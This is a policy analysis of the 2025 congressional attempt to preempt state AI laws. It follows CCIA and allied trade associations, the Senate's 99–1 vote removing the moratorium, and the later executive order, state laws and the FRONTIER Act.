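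Absence from one of these lists means little. The Senate Commerce Committee's later *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names 25 supporters of the framework and the SANDBOX Act, a separate bill. It includes INCOMPAS and Microsoft but not CTA, Google or, again, CCIA. Yet Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported in August that Google was among the companies preparing a new push against state AI laws.

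### One company, several associations

The number of supporters also overstates how many separate interests backed the moratorium, because large companies belong to several associations. Amazon, Google and Meta were CCIA members in October 2025. INCOMPAS's *Our Members* lists all three, plus Microsoft. Obsolete lists the same three as members of TechNet, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Executives from Google and Amazon sit on TechNet's executive council, as does the general counsel of Intuit, another CCIA member.

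Google was on Cruz's list under its own name. It also belonged to TechNet, which was on the list, and to INCOMPAS and CCIA, which were not. Counting Google and these three groups as separate supporters therefore counts Google four times.

Companies have reason to pay for several memberships because the associations have different strengths. CCIA goes to court and works on state policy. INCOMPAS knows broadband, which became useful when the Senate tied the moratorium to broadband grants. The U.S. Chamber can find a local business group in almost any senator's state. An association can also take an unpopular position so its members don't have to. Bloomberg Government reported that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations" in the moratorium debate, naming the Chamber and INCOMPAS.

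INCOMPAS is the best-documented example. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, summarizing a *Financial Times* report of 18 June, said that Pickering had lobbied for the moratorium on behalf of members that include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. INCOMPAS said that Amazon's cloud division and Meta had also joined its special AI program by January 2025. So at least three companies that belonged to CCIA that autumn had another association lobbying for the moratorium in June. This might help explain why CCIA did so little in public, since its largest members did not depend on it, though no one involved is known to have said so.

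### Did CCIA coordinate with its allies?

CCIA and the other associations took the same position on the moratorium and had some large members in common, but this doesn't prove that they planned anything together. Companies with similar interests often reach the same view on their own, and an association can learn its rivals' positions from their press releases.

Similar wording is also weak evidence of coordination. NetChoice, CTA, the Chamber and NVCA all cited a figure of more than 1,000 state AI bills, but that figure was widely used. CCIA's statement did not include it, or the word "patchwork".

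Pickering's letter and CCIA's budget article, published eight days apart, have more in common. Pickering expected AI to save the federal government "hundreds of billions of dollars" and complained that official estimates could not capture these savings. Wagener also wanted official estimates to count such gains. The two men may have discussed the argument with each other, or they may have realized separately that a budget bill needs budgetary arguments. The gains they described also came from partly different sources. Pickering's savings came from using AI inside the government, while much of Wagener's benefit was tax revenue from faster growth.

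CCIA has openly worked with these allies on other subjects. It and NetChoice jointly sued Florida and Texas over laws on how social media companies moderate content. CCIA has also joined NetChoice and TechNet in court briefs, including one in CCIA's list of news about *Washington v. Meta* and another in a copyright case about training AI.

No known document shows CCIA coordinating with other groups on the moratorium. The Chamber's letter proves coordination among its signers, but CCIA did not sign it. CCIA and its usual partners clearly know how to act jointly in public, so the lack of a joint letter is weak evidence against a formal joint campaign, though it isn't evidence about private contact, such as phone calls. The evidence supports calling CCIA an ally of these groups on the moratorium, but not a partner in their campaign.

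### Divisions within the AI industry

The AI companies did not all agree with the associations, but OpenAI openly favored blocking state laws. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the state-by-state approach "isn't working", and Altman said a patchwork would be "a real mess". Bellan and Zeff asked OpenAI to name a current state law that had held back its technology or its releases, and reported no example in reply. CCIA had the same difficulty naming one in October.

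Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He had some sympathy with its aims, but thought AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban and wanted a federal standard requiring leading developers to disclose how they test for serious risks. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

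Other companies' positions on the moratorium were less clear. Cohere, which develops language models, told Field that it wanted a consistent federal standard, which is not the same as wanting a moratorium. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, said it was confident it would do well under any rules. Microsoft's head of US government affairs warned against "50 conflicting approaches", but Obsolete found that Microsoft had not mentioned preemption in its earlier submission to the White House. Amazon had complained in its own submission about a patchwork of state laws, but had not explicitly asked Congress to override them.

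A company may disagree with a trade association it belongs to. TechNet has announced Anthropic as a member, and Obsolete counted it as one, but TechNet campaigned for the moratorium while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, attacked it. CCIA's members may have been divided as well. CCIA's statement gave the association's view, and there is no public record of whether it consulted Apple, Intel, eBay or any other member first.

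## Why did the Senate vote 99–1, and what did CCIA do next?

Senator Ted Cruz spent most of June 2025 trying to keep the moratorium in the budget bill, but on 1 July he voted to remove it. The fight over the moratorium was much closer than the 99–1 vote, and Cruz lost it when one Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, backed out of a deal.

### From a ban to a condition

The House version barred states from enforcing their AI laws. Because a ban neither spends nor raises money, it was vulnerable to challenge under the Byrd rule. On 5 June, Cruz's committee released a version that kept the ten-year term but put $500 million into Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), the federal broadband grant program. Axios reported that states regulating AI could not collect any of that money. This condition gave the moratorium a more direct effect on federal spending.

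The Senate parliamentarian concluded that Cruz's redesigned proposal complied with the Byrd rule, according to Inside Privacy, a Covington blog. Opponents could therefore no longer rely on an objection that takes 60 votes to overturn, and needed a majority of the Senate to vote the provision out.

### $500 million or $42 billion?

Senators disagreed about whether the text also endangered BEAD's existing $42 billion. On 25 June, Cruz released a revision meant to settle this. His committee said in a press release that the pause would bind a state "if-and only if" it chose to take a share of the new $500 million, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). His office added that the government had already committed all the older BEAD money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text still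 put conditions on the full $42 billion.

Split equally among fifty states, $42 billion would come to $840 million each, which few states could give up to keep their AI laws. The revision set aside $25 million of the new money for a federal agency to negotiate contracts with AI suppliers. An equal share of the rest would be $9.5 million, which a state might well give up.

Neither reading helped Cruz much. If he was right, the states with the most AI laws could keep those laws by turning down the money. In a letter to the Senate on 30 June, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) predicted that many such states would opt out and leave "the patchwork intact". If Cantwell was right, the moratorium would have reached nearly every state, but only by threatening rural broadband. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted the provision as "a single national standard for AI", which is hard to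 reconcile with Cruz's assurance that it was voluntary. CCIA had welcomed the House moratorium as a "consistent approach", but the Senate provision would have come close to one only if Cantwell was right.

The coalition also noted that the text did not specify whether a state that took the new money and then broke the conditions could lose its original BEAD award too.

### Who made the moratorium costly?

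Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that more than 260 state lawmakers signed a letter to Congress.

The governors were probably the hardest for Republican senators to ignore. They wrote to the party's leaders in both chambers, and CIO Dive named Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas as one of the signers. A Republican governor with a state AI law to defend is harder for those senators to dismiss as partisan than a Democratic attorney general. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican critics in the Senate mainly complained that their states already had valuable AI rules and that the pause put popular internet grants at risk. The second complaint resulted directly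 from the redesign that had satisfied the parliamentarian.

Child-safety groups gave opponents a cause that both parties shared. Signers of the coalition's letter ranged from the NAACP and Greenpeace USA to two groups on the right, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Institute for Family Studies. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to lawmakers.

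The moratorium also faced opposition in the House, where some members, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said they would not support the final bill if it contained the AI language. The House had passed its version by a single vote, so a victory for Cruz in the Senate might have endangered the whole bill.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Three Republican senators had publicly opposed the moratorium by 25 June: Blackburn, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Cruz concentrated on Blackburn, who had worked for years on children's online safety and whose state had passed the ELVIS Act, a law protecting performers' voices and likenesses from AI imitation.

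They announced a deal on 29 June. It cut the pause from ten years to five and, according to CFO Dive, exempted laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It kept the broadband condition. Lutnick called the deal a "pragmatic compromise", and Cruz said President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

But an exempt law also had to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to protect, appeared to qualify for the exemption because it protects voices and likenesses. It is aimed almost entirely at AI, though, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden, and a court might well have called that disproportionate.

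The Institute for Law & AI reached that conclusion in a comment reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The list of exempt laws ended with "common law" (rules that judges develop through their decisions), followed by a comma and the burden test. If the test applied only to common law, the moratorium would not have blocked the ELVIS Act. The institute thought the comma strongly suggested that the test applied to everything on the list. It added that a test for common law alone would have had little effect, because a general body of law is unlikely to burden AI disproportionately.

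That argument is good but not certain. A court could have held that a law aimed at AI imitation is proportionate because AI causes the harm. But states would have had to litigate the question separately for each law, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that this litigation might create another patchwork.

The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, thought the compromise was worse than the original in one respect, because it could block even long-standing common law. Someone suing over harm from an AI product might have had to argue about the burden on the company as well as its negligence.

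Blackburn backed out less than 24 hours after making the deal. She said in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and that Congress could not block state laws until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework". So she objected to overriding state laws before Congress had replaced them, not to preemption itself. In a floor speech quoted in Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, she listed bills on privacy and AI that Congress had failed to pass while the states acted.

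### How divided was the Senate?

Blackburn and Cantwell then sponsored an amendment to delete the provision. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) logged the result at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, after a night of votes on the budget bill. The amendment passed 99–1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it. The log doesn't include a reason for his vote. He voted against the budget bill itself that afternoon, so he was not simply defending his party's bill.

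Cruz had withdrawn the compromise by then, and he voted to delete his own provision. He blamed "outside interests" and said the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Simple arithmetic suggests that he had a chance, though he may have been too optimistic.

Democrats and their allies held 47 seats. If all of them voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to pass the amendment 51 to 49. Andrews counted four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the provision from the start, including Blackburn. If Blackburn had stuck to the deal and the other three had voted for the amendment, it would have failed on a 50–50 tie. Three other amendments failed on tied votes that day.

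This count is rough, because some Republicans may have kept their doubts private and the deal might have won over more of the critics. But a narrow majority against the moratorium is a better guess at the Senate's real division than 99 to 1. Once Cruz had given up, a vote to keep the moratorium would have achieved nothing, and a future opponent could have called it a vote against protecting children. Senators who had been ready to pass the moratorium therefore had good reason to vote to remove it.

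The vote still showed that almost no senator was willing to defend the moratorium once it was losing. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

### Preemption by executive order

Supporters tried again that autumn, when Congress considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be fighting state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to any BEAD money not meant for building networks. Cruz had tried to use the same program to get states to pause their laws.

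An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC made a similar objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted.

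Colorado changed its AI act before any court ruled on it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the act. On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers, which EPIC said dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, but Polis may have been willing to make it without them, since he had supported a federal moratorium a year earlier.

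### CCIA joins a coalition

On 28 January 2026, CCIA joined more than 40 other groups in signing Americans for Prosperity's letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Brian McMillan, CCIA's vice president for federal affairs, signed for the association. NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association also signed, but most of the signers were conservative or free-market policy groups.

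The signers asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it wrote a national framework. They argued that a few states could otherwise set rules for the whole country, and that compliance costs would hurt startups most. They also said existing laws would continue to apply, so AI would not go unregulated. CCIA had not mentioned startups or a later federal law in its May 2025 statement, but both were central to this letter.

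In the January letter, the signers did not say which state laws Congress should override, for how long, or what the national framework should require. Their request was closer to the moratorium than to CCIA's October 2025 request for federal legislation in chosen areas. They again put preemption first and the federal rules later, the order Blackburn had rejected.

CCIA's next statement was vaguer. On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations to Congress that included a "minimally burdensome national standard". *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Cooley, called them the administration's most concrete account yet of what it wanted from Congress. In CCIA's statement the same day, Schruers urged Congress to foster innovation and warned that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge" (CCIA, 2026).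 He did not mention preemption or state laws. The omission is odd, since CCIA had asked for preemption two months earlier, but a short statement is weak evidence that it had changed its position.

### A failed veto request in Connecticut

CCIA was also fighting state bills one at a time. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing on 4 March. After the bill passed, Kyle Sepe, a CCIA state policy manager, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. Sepe warned in the 7 May letter that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Lamont, a Democrat, signed it on 29 May.

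At least one major part of SB 5 is a poor example of the strict, conflicting rules CCIA feared. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, thought its rules on employment decisions were the most likely to affect businesses. Those rules require transparency and disclosure but no risk assessments or internal governance programs, and they apply to systems deployed from 1 October 2027. Colorado had moved to a notice-based law two weeks before Lamont signed SB 5. Two states are too few to show a trend, and their notices may differ in ways that cost money, but the two laws look more like convergence than the ever-growing conflict Wagener had predicted. SB 5 covers many other uses of AI, so CCIA may have had better grounds for objecting to other parts of it.

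CCIA repeated its patchwork argument on 1 December, when it published its 2026 report on state AI laws. The announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), said nearly every state with a legislative session that year had introduced AI bills. California had passed several on chatbots and digital replicas, and Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits of certain large AI developers. Megan Stokes, CCIA's state policy director, called a "consistent national approach" essential. CCIA warned of varying definitions and duties but, as in its earlier statements, did not name two laws that a company could not both obey.

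### The FRONTIER Act and the federal floor

By then, the leading House bill was moving away from what CCIA had asked for. Representatives Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first released it as a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026, with two colleagues from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, an idea for which Trahan had already faced significant criticism.

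On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill drawn from that work, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties depend on their size and include publishing information about their models, managing risks, undergoing independent audits and reporting incidents (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Unlike the moratorium, the bill would replace the state rules it blocked with federal ones.

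Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the preemption had no end date and that loose drafting might extend it to other safety laws. The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

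Even this version would have done little for many of CCIA's members. The loan-scoring program in the Colorado example is far smaller than a frontier model, and the bill would leave states free to regulate the lender that used it. Connecticut's rules for employers would probably survive too. The bill offered the most to companies that train the largest models, a group that might include Google and Meta but is unlikely to include eBay or Pinterest.

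Trahan changed the preemption clause on 19 November. Her summary of an updated bill called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text had not appeared by 29 November. To see the difference, suppose the federal law required one audit a year:

| A new state law requires | July bill | November floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two audits a year | blocked | survives |
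| One audit every two years | blocked | gives way |
| An annual audit by a state-approved auditor | blocked | survives if "more protective" |
| Employers to disclose AI used in hiring | survives | probably survives |

The third row could cause the most trouble. A state-approved auditor might be more rigorous or merely different, and someone would have to decide which. Developers would also have to follow the rules of every state that went beyond the federal requirements. CCIA had rejected this arrangement in its October 2025 filing.

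CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill, but that is weak evidence of its view. In its 1 December announcement, CCIA did not mention the FRONTIER Act or say whether a "consistent national approach" could include a floor. Schruers was due to speak that afternoon on a panel about preemption, and one of the questions to watch in Broadband Breakfast's preview was whether CCIA would accept a floor.

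The politics have also become harder for CCIA, because Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and any bill not passed by then will have to start again. CCIA may have to choose between a federal law that lets states set stricter rules and no federal law.
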